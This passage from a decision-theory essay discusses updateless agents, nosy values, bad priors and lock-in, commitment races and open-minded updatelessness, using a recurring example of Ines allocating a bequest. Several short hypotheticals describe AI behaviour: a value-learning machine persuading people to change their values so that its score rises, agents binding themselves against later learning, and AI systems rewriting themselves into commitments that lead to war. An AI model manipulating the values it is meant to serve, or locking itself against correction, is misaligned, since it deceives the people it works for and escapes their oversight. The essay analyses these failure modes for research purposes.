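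The commenter asked whether making the hypotheses nosy removes this distinction, and under the updateless rule it does. An agent that is certain that it wants both goods, and values a universe of rainbows at 50 and a universe of puppies at 45, ranks the four policies exactly as the uncertain agent does, so the uncertain agent's behavior doesn't reveal its uncertainty. If each hypothesis instead counts only its own world, the agent that wants both still makes rainbows everywhere, while the uncertain agent waits to find out what humans value.

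Demski answered that people shouldn't insist on maximising expected utility by their stated model when another policy is provably better by their true values. The policy he has in mind comes from his own proposal, in which the hypotheses bargain so that none does worse than it would under an agent that conditions. He compared this to statistical methods whose guarantees about a quantity hold whatever its true value is. But the guarantee doesn't show that always making rainbows is a mistake, because whether that policy beats making what humans value depends on what they value. If they value rainbows, always making rainbows scores 200 and making what they value scores 100. If they value puppies, the scores are 0 and 90.

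He also described the result for people who love puppies as an avoidable catastrophe. If so, a score of zero may be too high. Suppose each hypothesis assigns −50 when neither world contains any of its good. Always making rainbows then averages (200 − 50) / 2 = 75, and making what humans value still averages 95. But making the good humans don't value also averages 95, as does filling half of each universe with each good. The lower score gives the agent a reason to make some of both, but no reason to find out which one humans value.

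In an earlier draft that Demski posted with his reply, he came close to accepting the objection. He wrote that the case for tying an AI's values to ours seems to assume that our values aren't nosy. He also mentioned a possible defence he hadn't been making, which treats uncertainty about values as too deep for probabilities. Without probabilities, the agent couldn't average 200 and 0 to get 100, and if it wanted to guard against the worst case, it would prefer a policy that never scores below 90. That would be a different theory of choice from the one the updateless rule uses.

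His reply also assumes that people have true values to discover. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought* disputes this. The commenter has never eaten escamoles (ant larvae) and expects that trying them would reveal what they are like to eat, not a liking or dislike that already existed. The commenter also argues that when teenagers outgrow something they valued, their values have changed, and compares this to wine maturing in a barrel.

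This objection is a bigger problem for Ines than for Demski's machine. The machine only needs to learn what people care about at the time it starts up, and people can care about things they can't write down. But if Ines's reading makes her care about welfare, she had no hidden concern for it to discover that morning, and her 50–50 would be a forecast of what she will come to value.

### Matching values only where the agent observes them

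Another commenter on *Geometric UDT* doubted that uncertainty about true values played any part in the example. The agent expects to observe people, model them as having certain values, and act on the model. If it is updateless, it averages over all the values it might have found and maximises the average, which prevents it from learning. As a "cheap fix", the commenter suggested that the designers should have told the agent to make its outputs match the values it observes locally, rather than try to satisfy those values everywhere.

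In Demski's example, this works. Rainbows in puppy-world no longer add to the scores, because they don't match what the agent observes there. The scores go back to 95, 50, 45 and 0, and the updateless agent makes what humans value. The agent's goal leaves out nosy hypotheses' concern for other worlds, so nobody has to show that those hypotheses are false.

How much else the agent gives up depends on what "locally" means. It might mean judging each world by the values the agent observes there, no matter how the agent's acts affect that world. Such an agent can still pay Omega after tails, because people in the heads-world value money too. Or it might mean judging each act only by its effects in the world where the agent takes it, and then the agent will refuse to pay.

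On either reading, the agent will disregard any real concern people have for other worlds. In Ngo's lollipop example, local matching would give an agent that wants both goods an average of 2.75 of each instead of 5. Local matching therefore suits people who want each version of themselves to get what that version values, but it fails people who object to torture wherever it happens.

The agent might also change the values it is supposed to match. Suppose the machine can persuade people in puppy-world to love rainbows before it observes what they value. If the score depends on what they value afterwards, the machine gets 100 there instead of 90, and its average rises from 95 to 100. Armstrong warned about this kind of manipulation, and the designers would need a further condition like his to prevent it.

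## Does fixing the policy early lock in mistakes?

Nosy values can stop an updateless agent from acting on what it learns, and so can a bad prior, even if the agent's values are ordinary. If the prior gave too much weight to some strange possibility, the agent may keep acting for the sake of that possibility long after seeing that it is false. This is lock-in, meaning that a commitment keeps governing the agent's actions after the agent could have seen that it was a mistake.

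### Paying every week

In a 2024 essay, Demski extends the counterfactual mugging. The coin lands tails and you pay Omega $100. A week later Omega asks for another $100 because of the same toss, and it will keep asking every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 every week that you would have paid after tails.

The deal is equally good every week when judged by the prior. Over fifty years, a policy of paying costs $260,000 if the coin lands tails and brings in $26 million if it lands heads, so an updateless agent pays for as long as Omega keeps asking. Demski expects that many people who would pay at first will feel foolish by the hundredth week, when they have given up $10,000 for the sake of an outcome that didn't happen.

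Several readers did not share Demski's intuition. Dai thought the agent's behaviour was fine, and another commenter saw little difference between this case and a single visit in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Demski later accepted that the example persuades only people who already share his intuition. If the coin was fair, someone who keeps paying has been unlucky but has made no mistake, because their policy was a good bet.

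This is harder to say when Omega uses a digit in the binary expansion of pi instead of a coin. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit may give 0 and 1 equal probability, but the digit could never have been different. One reader would have paid for the coin every time but leaned towards never paying for the digit, because a world with a different digit would contradict other things we know. The prior of one half reflects only the agent's ignorance here, and it is less clear why an agent that has since learned the digit should keep paying $100 a week because it once didn't know it.

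### Lizard World

In Demski's next example, the agent has a plainly bad prior. It gives probability one half to being on Earth, where Omega will offer the counterfactual mugging, and one half to being in Lizard World. The lizards admire agents that condition on what they see. They can tell what policy an agent has, and they give R dollars to any agent that would refuse to pay Omega on Earth.

| Policy for Earth | Worth on Earth | Worth in Lizard World | Average by the prior |
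|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Omega | $4,950 | $0 | $2,475 |
| Refuse | $0 | R | R / 2 |

If R is more than $4,950, the agent refuses, even after forty years on Earth without meeting a lizard of this kind, because the table uses only the probabilities the agent started with. The usual claim that updateless agents pay Omega is therefore true only if nothing else in the prior outweighs the mugging, which Demski thinks is a large assumption.

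Giving Lizard World a lower probability helps only if something also limits the reward. If Lizard World has prior probability q, the agent refuses whenever the reward R is more than $4,950 × (1 − q) / q. For a q of one in a million, this threshold is about $4.95 billion, and the imagined reward could be larger than that.

An agent could avoid the problem by giving Lizard World no probability, but it would have to know in advance which strange worlds to leave out. Agents that have to learn what sort of world they are in usually start with a broad prior. A standard example is the Solomonoff prior, which gives some probability to every world that a computer program could generate, and more to those with shorter programs.

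One commenter replied that a broad prior will also contain worlds that reward the opposite behaviour, so Lizard World changes the agent's policy only if it outweighs them. Suppose Earth has a probability of 50%, Lizard World has 26%, and a world that pays R to agents who would pay Omega has 24%. The agent then refuses to pay Omega only if 0.02 × R is more than $2,475, so R must exceed $123,750. Demski admitted he had overstated how common the problem would be, but he doubted that everything would cancel out. He still expected an agent with a broad prior would often respond more to imaginary worlds than to what it knew about its own.

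The same thing can happen to a value-forming rule. Suppose again that the essay that persuades Ines is always the right one, so that following her convictions scores 100, while keeping her present values and splitting the money scores 80. Before she opens the donor's will, she thinks there is a 10% chance that it contains a clause offering her a second bequest, worth 300 points. A panel of infallible judges of character will release this bequest, but only if she is someone who would never let an essay change her values, even if the will had no such clause.

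A rule of letting the essays change her values scores 100, and a rule against it scores 80 + 0.1 × 300 = 110, so an updateless Ines adopts the rule against it. She then opens the will and finds no clause. She reads both essays and lets neither change her values, though one would have shown her something true about what matters. She does this for the sake of a world she knows isn't the actual one, even though her values aren't nosy, since the second bequest counts only in the world where it exists.

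### A reason by whose prior?

In Demski's essay, an imaginary critic says that an updateless agent departs from what looks best in its actual situation only for a good reason. Ines's reason was the chance of a second bequest. Demski replies that a reason from the prior is good only if the prior is good. Decision theorists usually take a good prior for granted, because they stipulate the probabilities when they describe a problem.

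The critic answers that an agent has to trust its own prior because it is the most accurate description of the world the agent can give. Under fairly general conditions, an agent that judges sets of beliefs by how useful they will be for its later decisions will rate its own highest. But Demski points out that this result applies only to rival beliefs that the agent can write out in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers because he has seen more, without knowing what his beliefs are. She can think the same about her own beliefs next year.

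The critic sees no need to replace the prior in such cases. If Alice trusts Bob about whether it will rain, and learns that he gives rain a probability of 0.7, she can treat that as an observation and give rain 0.7 herself. Her prior already covers this, because it includes her trust in Bob. Demski answers that her prior would then have to include every set of beliefs Bob might hold. It may be unable to include them all if his beliefs are as detailed as hers, and a person's later beliefs are often more detailed than their earlier ones.

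Demski argues that even a defender of updatelessness would want to revise a prior. The argument asks the critic to imagine that we have discovered the correct human utility function and can build an updateless AI that uses it, so we only have to choose a prior. The critic wants the AI to have exactly our prior, because a broader one would lead it to sacrifice things we care about for worlds we don't believe in, and a better-informed one might lead it to refuse bargains we would have wanted it to make.

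We don't know exactly what our own prior is. Suppose we have narrowed it down to two candidates, P₁ and P₂, and can't tell which is ours, though the AI will be able to. Our prior is in fact P₁, and P₂ is so bad that even an AI that mixed the two equally would cause a catastrophe, as judged by P₁. The critic agrees that the AI should find out which prior is ours and drop the other.

A version with lizards shows how the mixture goes wrong. If P₁ gives Lizard World almost no probability and P₂ gives it 80%, the equal mixture gives it 40%. An AI using the mixture refuses to pay Omega on Earth whenever the lizards' reward is above $7,425, although under P₁ each refusal has an expected loss of $4,950. The AI could learn from observing humans that P₁ is theirs and still refuse, because the best policy under the mixture does not take this information into account.

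Demski concludes that people are in the AI's position. We aren't certain which prior we should use, and we learn more about this as we go, so we should revise our prior too. He first describes this as uncertainty about our own beliefs, then refines it to uncertainty about which beliefs we endorse. Ines can ask whether she endorses the 10% she gave to the odd clause. On reflection she may decide that she never had any reason to give it more than one in a million, and the rule of never letting an essay change her would then score only a little over 80. But if she has to stick to her original prior, she can't act on this discovery.

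### Two conditions for learning

Demski suggests two conditions that would make an updateless agent learn eventually. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and Pₙ that prior conditioned on the agent's first n observations.

- **Learning-UDT:** for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are those that an updateless agent with the prior Pₙ would make.
- **Eventual Learning:** at each time t, the agent makes the decision that an updateless agent with the prior P_f(t) would make, where f(t) never decreases and grows without limit.

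Under Eventual Learning, the agent acts only on older observations, but it takes later ones into account as time passes. For example, suppose it makes one observation a week and f(t) is t / 10, rounded down. In week 50, it chooses as though it had seen only the first five weeks. In the repeated mugging, it learns in week 1 that the coin landed tails, but it doesn't act on this until week 10. It pays Omega nine times and then stops, a policy that costs $900 on tails and earns $90,000 on heads. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, however, the agent always pays, because it never acts on a toss in the week when Omega asks about it. Similarly, if the agent's first week shows that it is on Earth, it stops taking the lizards' reward into account from week 10.

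The function f can also grow too fast. Setting f(t) equal to t satisfies the definition, but an agent that does this acts on everything it has seen and never pays Omega. Demski intends a slower rate, although the definition doesn't require one.

Learning-UDT is more demanding because the agent's later decisions have to be right according to P₀ and every later Pₙ. No agent can manage this in the repeated mugging with a single coin. According to P₀, it should pay every week, but according to P₁, which includes the news that the coin landed tails, it should never pay. An agent can satisfy the condition only if its prior rules out cases like this, where what it does in one world goes on affecting another world forever. Demski doesn't know whether anyone can construct such a prior that is still broad enough for the agent to learn about many kinds of problem.

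Demski's imaginary critic objects to both conditions, arguing that if the world might contain a weekly Omega or generous lizards, a prior that excludes them is plainly wrong. Demski grants for the sake of argument that the world might contain them, but compares the exclusion to an assumption learning theorists already make, that the world has no traps from which an agent could never recover. Nobody believes this of the real world, but theorists assume it because an agent that feared a trap in every untried action would never explore.

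The critic objects that the agent will want to get rid of Eventual Learning. In week 5 the agent still judges by P₀, and it can foresee that it will stop paying in week 10. By P₀, each week it doesn't pay loses $4,950, so it has a reason to bind itself to keep paying. Demski replied that agents with broad priors may well rewrite themselves anyway, out of ignorance, and that if he can see that updateless agents have trouble learning, so can a rational agent. He uses Eventual Learning to show what updateless agents can fail to do, and does not claim that it is a true requirement of rationality.

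The later theorems of Demski and colleagues give conditions under which an updateless agent won't want to modify itself. They don't help against a bad prior, because every expected utility in them uses the agent's own subjective probabilities. An agent that believes in lizards can meet every condition, and the theorems then imply that it will never want to repair itself.

### Learning or philosophy?

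Dai doubted that the problem is special to updateless agents. An ordinary Bayesian might give a high prior probability to a god who never intervenes in this world but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat apples. In both cases the solution seems to be a reasonable prior, which would give such beings very little probability. Dai sees working out what our priors should be as part of philosophy. He wasn't sure that Demski's examples had much to do with learning.

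Demski agreed that the philosophical problems are closely related, but he thought updateless agents were significantly worse off. An ordinary Bayesian can lower the god's probability in response to evidence. A preference for simple hypotheses also helps, and so can direct feedback that corrects the agent's estimates of how good its options are. None of these helps an updateless agent much with Lizard World. The agent uses Lizard World's prior probability whatever the evidence, and feedback about Earth doesn't change that probability. A preference for simplicity may not help either, because a hypothesis about lizards who reward a certain policy everywhere isn't obviously very complicated.

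Demski's reply works for false beliefs that evidence could expose, such as Ines's belief about the odd clause, which she can check by opening the will. It doesn't work for Dai's example of a god who never intervenes. Such a god leaves no traces, so everything the Bayesian sees in this life is equally likely whether or not the god exists, and conditioning doesn't change the probability. Here the Bayesian depends on a good prior just as much as the updateless agent does.

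If Dai is right that the solution is philosophical, committing to a policy early is still dangerous, because the agent would commit before doing the philosophy. In the comments on Demski's 2019 essay *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, one reader suggested that an AI should use its computing power to look for flaws in decision theories before relying on any one of them.

### Can an agent tell which updates are safe?

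Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on updatelessness, thinks the problem has no general solution. Suppose Omega will base its game on whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even. An agent that finds out beforehand and lets its choice depend on the answer loses the gains from a policy that covers both possibilities. But knowing the digit may be useful for other things. If the agent could list in advance every occasion when it would need the digit, such as a quiz show question, it could use the digit then and ignore it otherwise. Agents can rarely make such a list, and they face the same choice about every other fact they might learn.

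Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, since it can respond to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepts this as a description of the ideal, but worries that the earlier self's wishes may be foolish, because that self knew very little when it formed them. The resulting behaviour is the best possible by the earlier self's prior, and the agent has no other standard to judge it by.

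Soto argues that an agent can't use information and also keep the advantage of not letting it affect its choices, even if it learns everything first and then decides which information to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, it has already given up the advantage, and if not, it is choosing by its old prior again. The same problem applies to Demski's suggestion that an agent should revise its prior as it learns which beliefs it endorses. Soto saw no reason why this kind of update should be safe, since somebody could punish an agent for it just as the lizards punish agents for paying.

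Demski thought an agent could still have some of both. It could pay Omega a limited number of times, or on some fraction of occasions, gaining something from its policy without giving up too much in any one world. Soto said that this divides the occasions between two ways of choosing but doesn't reduce the conflict on any of them. Demski pointed out that the two positions are compatible. The nine payments under Eventual Learning are an example of his compromise, but the theory gives no reason to prefer nine to four or ninety.

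According to Soto, the remaining task is to study the particular case: which priors people have, what the world is like, and what kinds of discovery have usually been safe to act on. Ines could make some progress on this. She has good reason to expect that acting on the contents of the will is safe, because hardly anyone rewards people for ignoring a will. Acting on her feeling that the first essay has convinced her is more dangerous, because she knows she would have felt that way either way.

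### Why commit early at all?

If early commitments are so risky, an agent needs a strong reason to make one. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* discusses why someone who wasn't born updateless might start behaving that way, when that means acting badly by their current standards.

The reason for fixing the policy early is strongest when doing so makes the agent itself better off. For example, suppose a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box. The agent may also take an open box containing $1,000. The agent can think for much longer than the predictor, so it could work out what the predictor has done and then take both boxes. But the predictor would foresee this and leave the closed box empty. An agent that settles on taking one box before working out what the predictor has done gets the $1,000,000.

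In *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Demski contrasts this with the counterfactual mugging, where the gain goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in when it pays. The size of that gain depends entirely on the prior, so a bad prior does much more damage in cases like the mugging than in cases like the boxes. Ines's plan to split the bequest is like the mugging, because the gain that makes up for the loss on her own branch occurs on the other branch.

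Dealing with other agents gives a different reason to commit early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will themselves give in to a credible threat, so each gains by committing before the others do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and the first to throw their steering wheel out of the window wins because the other then has to swerve.

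An agent commits "first" if it chooses before learning of the other's commitment, even if it chooses later by the clock. An agent that works out what the other will do can be like the driver in a game of chicken who sees the other driver's steering wheel fly past. This creates pressure to commit before thinking too hard about the other side. Becoming updateless is an extreme way to do this, since it resembles making many commitments at once.

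Committing early can lead both drivers to crash. Suppose a driver loses 1 point by swerving while the other goes straight, gains 1 by going straight while the other swerves, and loses 10 in a crash. A driver who waits to see what the other does will end up swerving and score −1. A driver who commits at once to going straight, and who thinks the other will swerve with probability d, expects d − 10 × (1 − d) = 11d − 10. Committing is better whenever d is above 9/11, or about 82%. If both drivers start out 90% sure the other will swerve, both commit by throwing out their steering wheels, and they crash. A little more thought about the other driver might have changed their minds, but each avoided it for fear of becoming the one who gives in.

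*The Commitment Races problem* gives a less exaggerated example, in which two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies. One regards any demand beyond a certain formula for a fair split as bullying, and the other uses a slightly different formula. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into all-out war. Neither was aggressive by its own standards, but each had fixed a small part of its values, its idea of what counts as fair, before finding out what others thought.

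An obvious objection is that a clever agent would see the danger and choose its commitments more carefully. Kokotajlo replies that such an agent does have a reason to think for longer, but the advantage of going first pushes it to commit sooner, and with less understanding, than it otherwise would. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent should not simulate the other side before committing. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the method might stop a small clash between commitments from growing into a disaster.

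In these races, committing early gives an agent an advantage only over others who can predict or discover the commitment and will change what they do because of it. Nobody is trying to outmanoeuvre Ines while she reads two essays, so she has no reason of this kind to hurry. A government or an AI system that others watch closely might have one.

People are also bad at making binding commitments, which may be lucky. When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he now says he is glad he couldn't really commit to anything at the time. He also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. If she had been able to commit to that, things might have gone very badly.

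### Commitments as parts that stop learning

People sometimes end up with commitments they can't easily undo. Ngo compares a commitment to a part of the agent that keeps its vote but stops learning. If that comparison is right, Pettigrew's committee already includes a commitment whenever Ines's earlier self has a vote, because that self will never read the essays.

In this picture, a commitment has two drawbacks. The frozen part will sometimes vote for something stupid, and the agent has to keep storing that part. Ngo expects storage to be a small burden for an agent that becomes much more capable over time. The stupid votes seem more serious. If the other parts agree that the frozen part is wrong, they will outvote it and its mistake will do no harm, unless it has more than half of the vote. So the amount of lock-in depends on the voting weights as well as on how early the agent froze the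 part.

Ngo sees something similar in human psychology, where some beliefs keep influencing people while hardly responding to evidence. He thinks this can be useful. A strong fear of death keeps people alive even after they hear a clever argument against fearing death, and a person who reliably flies into a rage when mistreated is harder to mistreat. Ngo suggests, in what he calls a provocative way to put the point, that trauma is how evolution implements updateless decision theory. Someone whom society frightened into obedience as a child may keep obeying as an adult, when they have more options. He adds that trauma is a poor solution in many ways, and that updateless commitments are poor for the same reason, because they form too early for anyone to have found a better alternative.

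The analogy suggests another danger in fixing a value-forming rule, which is that someone else may choose it for their own benefit. Parents or society decide that a child should learn to obey, and they may benefit from the child's obedience. Ngo notes that a culture is more likely to survive if it can teach children lessons that stick. This helps such lessons spread whether or not they are good for the children.

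### Deciding from slightly less knowledge

There are many positions between refusing all commitments and freezing everything at the start. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski described an agent that thinks for a short time, chooses a policy for using whatever it works out later, and then thinks for much longer. If the first period is too short, the agent chooses its policy while its beliefs are still chaotic. If it is too long, the agent has already learned things it would have done better to ignore. Demski called this a dirty trick because he had no principle for setting the length, and he noted that the policy is "locked-in" once the agent has chosen it.

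An early policy can include an instruction to wait. Demski points out in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that deciding earlier is never worse if one of the options is to decide later. But this works only if the agent's early beliefs are good enough for it to recognize how poor they are, and the best available theory of reasoning with limited time guarantees almost nothing about beliefs formed early. When two updateless agents meet, they are under pressure to decide early instead of waiting, and the result is what he calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

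Soto favours letting the part of the agent that chooses the policy keep learning too, but much more slowly than the part that carries it out. The agent would pay Omega for a long time and then perhaps change its mind. A commenter on Ngo's post suggested choosing the policy as if one knew modestly less than one does, and applying it only to the medium term. The commenter thought this would also make agents easier to deal with, since others could work out such a policy and rely on it. For commitment races, another proposal adds a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding, during which each side can see what the others intend and withdraw.

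For Ines, a policy of this kind could be a card that sets out how to divide the bequest and expires after a year. She would write it after asking earlier readers about the essays but before reading either one, so the order of the pile would not affect her decision. If her prior contained a mistake as foolish as the odd clause, it would bind her for only a year.

It works because she will have spent the money before the card expires. A rule for forming her values over a lifetime has no such end point. If she reviews the rule every year, then by the time she does, she will have read one of the essays first and will judge the rule by the values that essay gave her. She could instead use the values she held a few years earlier, as in a slow version of Eventual Learning, but after a few more years those too will be values she held after reading the essays. Shorter commitments therefore give her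 less protection from the accidents of her own reflection.

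## Can the policy be reopened when the agent conceives of something new?

Instead of putting an expiry date on her card, Ines could agree to reconsider it only if she thinks of something that had not occurred to her when she wrote it. The essays would then give her no reason to reopen it, because she had already heard both arguments, but she could still respond to a new idea.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin develop a rule of this kind in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023). They worry that early AI systems might race to make commitments based on priors that omit something important, such as what the other side regards as fair. Their examples concern beliefs about opponents, and the paper leaves open whether an agent should treat its values the same way.

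### Uncertainty and unawareness

Being unaware of a possibility means never having thought of it, which is different from being uncertain whether it holds. For example, a player might be halfway through a board game before she discovers a rule she had never imagined. This kind of discovery is called awareness growth, and it differs from ordinary learning.

Suppose Ines is certain that either the welfare essay or the promise essay is right. Conditioning never adds a possibility, so she will stay certain of this whatever she observes. If she then thinks of a third view, incompatible with both, conditioning gives it a probability of zero. To give it any weight, she has to write a new prior that includes it.

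A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the new possibility and keeps its original policy. An open-minded one revises its prior to include the possibility, works out which policy it should have chosen at the outset given that prior, and follows that policy from then on. It can choose only among policies consistent with what it has already done.

Closed-mindedness keeps an agent consistent over time, but sometimes the old plan no longer gives any guidance. For example, the newly discovered rule in the board game may forbid the move the player had planned. She could then make the permitted move closest to it, or be open-minded just this once.

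The agent has to revise its prior to the one it should have started with, judged by what it can now conceive of. Macé and colleagues don't say how to find that prior. They like the idea of an agent with principles for assigning a prior to any list of possibilities, and they allow those principles to change as the agent reflects. In a comment on Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, one of them says that the original idea was to revise the prior either after becoming aware of new possibilities or through "philosophy" about how to set priors. Demski's proposal to revise a prior on learning which beliefs one endorses is a revision of the second kind.

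### Alice and the driver who always dares

In the main example, Alice plays Chicken against an opponent who moves first but can predict her whole policy. An ordinary opponent swerves if he predicts that she will dare whatever he does, and dares if he predicts that she will swerve in response. Alice scores 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if they crash. She settles on always daring because she expects him to foresee this and swerve.

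It hasn't occurred to Alice that an opponent might dare regardless of her policy. Macé and colleagues call such an opponent crazy, but he need not be irrational. He may have mispredicted her, or committed to a principle of fairness she has never heard of. Alice now sees her opponent dare, which she had thought impossible, and so the possibility occurs to her. Let p be the probability she should have assigned to this possibility before the game began.

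| Alice's policy | Against an ordinary opponent | Against one who always dares | Average by the revised prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare whatever he does | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve if he dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

An open-minded Alice swerves if p is above 1/10. For instance, if she thinks the right prior treats both kinds of opponent as equally likely, daring is worth −5, so she swerves. She might instead ask what kinds of evolutionary process shape the opponents she could meet, and how often each produces drivers who always dare.

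Alice is still updateless, because she doesn't raise p when she sees him dare. An agent that updated on what it saw would swerve at any p, since daring against someone who has already dared yields −10 and swerving yields −1. If p is 1/20, the open-minded Alice dares, because daring is worth −0.5 by her revised prior. A commenter compares this with the philosopher Chris Meacham's view that people should estimate the credences they started with and act on the plan those credences favour.

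### Making someone think of it on purpose

Suppose p is one half, so that Alice will swerve once she has thought of drivers who always dare. An ordinary opponent can predict this, so he dares. That makes her think of such drivers, and she swerves. She scores −1 against him, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have scored 0.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary does best by making it aware of something and, judged by the agent's new beliefs, its new policy does worse against that adversary than its old one would have. They define a variant of open-mindedness that avoids this. The agent revises its policy after its awareness grows unless doing so would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps a policy it found acceptable before. The unexploitable Alice always dares, so she crashes if she meets a driver who also always dares, even though she has become aware that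 he may be such a driver.

Swerving if her opponent dares loses Alice 1 point against ordinary opponents and saves her 9 against those who always dare. It is therefore the only policy that is best from the outset when 9p is more than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 1/10. Only daring resists the trick, so in that case no rule for choosing between the policies can give Alice both advantages. The same conflict arises whenever an adversary can reveal something that changes the agent's mind in the adversary's favour, if the change hurts the agent in worlds where that adversary is present but benefits it on average across all the worlds in its prior.

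Macé and colleagues prefer the policy that is best from the outset, and think the unexploitable variant gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. If Alice endorses her revised prior, then occasionally losing to a trickster is part of the policy she would have wanted from the start.

In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, one reader objects that Alice shouldn't need to revise anything, because if she suspects that her list of opponents is incomplete, she can allow for this in her probabilities from the start. One of its authors agrees that she should include a catch-all hypothesis that her opponent is none of those she has thought of, and that this might stop her from making a rash commitment. But she still has to decide what to do when a particular new opponent occurs to her. If she gave the catch-all 5%, for example, she doesn't yet know how much of that she should have given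 to drivers who always dare.

Kokotajlo, who wrote about commitment races in 2019, calls reconstructing a prior "fishy". An agent can behave strangely to make others add that behaviour to their priors, so he expects agents to race to influence each other's awareness much as they race to commit. He sees no reason to be less concerned about this than about ordinary threats.

The reply is that Alice would also have chosen to swerve if she had known about such drivers from the start, and ordinary opponents would have taken advantage of her then too. Open-mindedness leaves her no worse off than full awareness would, and it rewards opponents only for telling her things she would have wanted to know. Kokotajlo finds it plausible that her reconstructed prior would be harder for an opponent to change than her current beliefs, since behaviour she has already conceived of won't change that prior.

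The reply seems right as long as Alice chooses p well. But if p should be 2%, and the shock of seeing someone dare makes her choose 50%, she will adopt a policy worth −1 instead of daring, which was worth −0.2. An opponent can profit from that mistake as well as from her awareness.

### How likely is a new idea?

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a partial answer, which they call reverse Bayesianism. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), state the rule for any two incompatible basic possibilities A and B that a person had already thought of. If P is the person's probability function before the new idea and P₊ the one after it, then

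P₊(A) / P₊(B) = P(A) / P(B).

Suppose you don't know which film your local cinema is showing tonight, but you think it is twice as likely to be in German as in French. You have considered only thrillers and comedies, and then you realise it could be a drama. Under the rule, you should still think German is twice as likely as French. The rule doesn't determine how likely you should think a drama is.

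Steele and Stefánsson find this attractive in simple cases but deny that rationality requires it in general, because a new idea can affect how the old ones compare. For example, if dramas at that cinema are nearly always French, thinking of dramas should make French more likely relative to German. They argue that awareness growth replaces the whole space of possibilities, so nobody can cleanly separate the beliefs it affects from those it doesn't.

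Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021) uses two cases to make the difficulty precise. In one, you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. You would naturally move some probability from both men to this other tenant, so that the landlord and Bob have 0.4 each and the other tenant has 0.2.

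The other case concerns a fair ten-pence coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and the lion 0.5 each. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads corresponds to the landlord in the previous case, the lion to Bob, and Stonehenge to the other tenant. But if you again kept the first two probabilities equal, you might give heads only 0.4, even though the coin is fair. Here heads should stay at 0.5, and the lion and Stonehenge should share the other half.

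Applied without restriction, reverse Bayesianism fails in both cases. You used to give "the singer is a tenant" and "the singer is Bob" the same probability, so their ratio would have to stay at one, leaving no probability that the singer is the other tenant. Steele and Stefánsson's restricted version, which applies only where the new possibilities don't bear on how A and B compare, allows the natural answer about the flat but gives the wrong one about the coin.

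In *Awareness revision and belief extension* (2024), Roussos replies to Mahtani by dividing awareness growth into two stages. The agent first revises the set of possibilities it recognises, then extends its beliefs to them. Roussos argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. According to Pettigrew, epistemologists still have no satisfactory account of how awareness growth should change probabilities.

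New ideas also tend to come with ordinary evidence. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) sets out a more general rule that includes a conditioning step and reduces to reverse Bayesianism when there is nothing to condition on. Alice needs to separate the new idea from the evidence, because seeing her opponent dare both gives her a new hypothesis and supports it. To be open-minded and updateless, she has to keep the hypothesis but set the support aside. Kokotajlo doubts that conceiving of a hypothesis and gaining evidence are really distinct. If he is right, her revised prior will contain some of what she has just seen.

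### A class of beings nobody had thought of

An example shows what open-mindedness about values might involve. Suppose Ines has written the more ambitious version of her card, the rule that she will form her values by giving the two essays equal weight. The welfare essay is about human welfare, and it has never occurred to her that insects could matter morally. She then learns from a leaflet that the nets carry an insecticide that kills enormous numbers of mosquitoes. The leaflet also contains an argument that mosquitoes can suffer.

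A closed-minded Ines keeps weighing the two essays equally and splits the money. Even if insects do matter, she will disregard them for as long as she follows her rule. An open-minded Ines adds a third value hypothesis, on which all welfare counts, including that of insects. The scores for the two original hypotheses don't change.

| Use of the $100,000 | If promises bind her | If only human welfare counts | If all welfare counts |
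|---|---|---|---|
| All on nets | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| All on the organ | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Split | 80 | 80 | 20 |

Suppose she decides that she should have given the new hypothesis a probability of 25%. If it resembles the other tenant, that probability comes equally from the two old hypotheses, which fall to 37.5% each. Splitting the money then scores 65, against 60 for the organ and 45 for the nets. But the new hypothesis may be more like the Stonehenge coin, since it is another version of the idea that welfare is what counts, and she had already given that idea 50%. In that case promises stay at 50% and human welfare falls to 25%. Splitting still scores 65, but the organ now scores 72.5.

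So Ines can accept the same new idea, give it the same probability, and still not know what to do with $80,000. She needs a view about how her old hypotheses relate to the new one, and her original prior could not have contained that view because she had never thought of the new hypothesis.

### What is "the policy I should have chosen"?

This calculation assumes that Ines can be right or wrong about whether insects matter. On that assumption, she is in much the same position as Alice. Her prior lacked a hypothesis, and she should have chosen the policy that scores best once that hypothesis is added to her prior.

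The phrase is harder to interpret if her values are not opinions about anything. The leaflet may then have changed what she wants, leaving her with two utility functions for judging the original choice. The one she had that morning gives insects no weight, so by that standard splitting the money was right and she has no reason to reopen her rule. She should have favoured the organ according to the one she has now.

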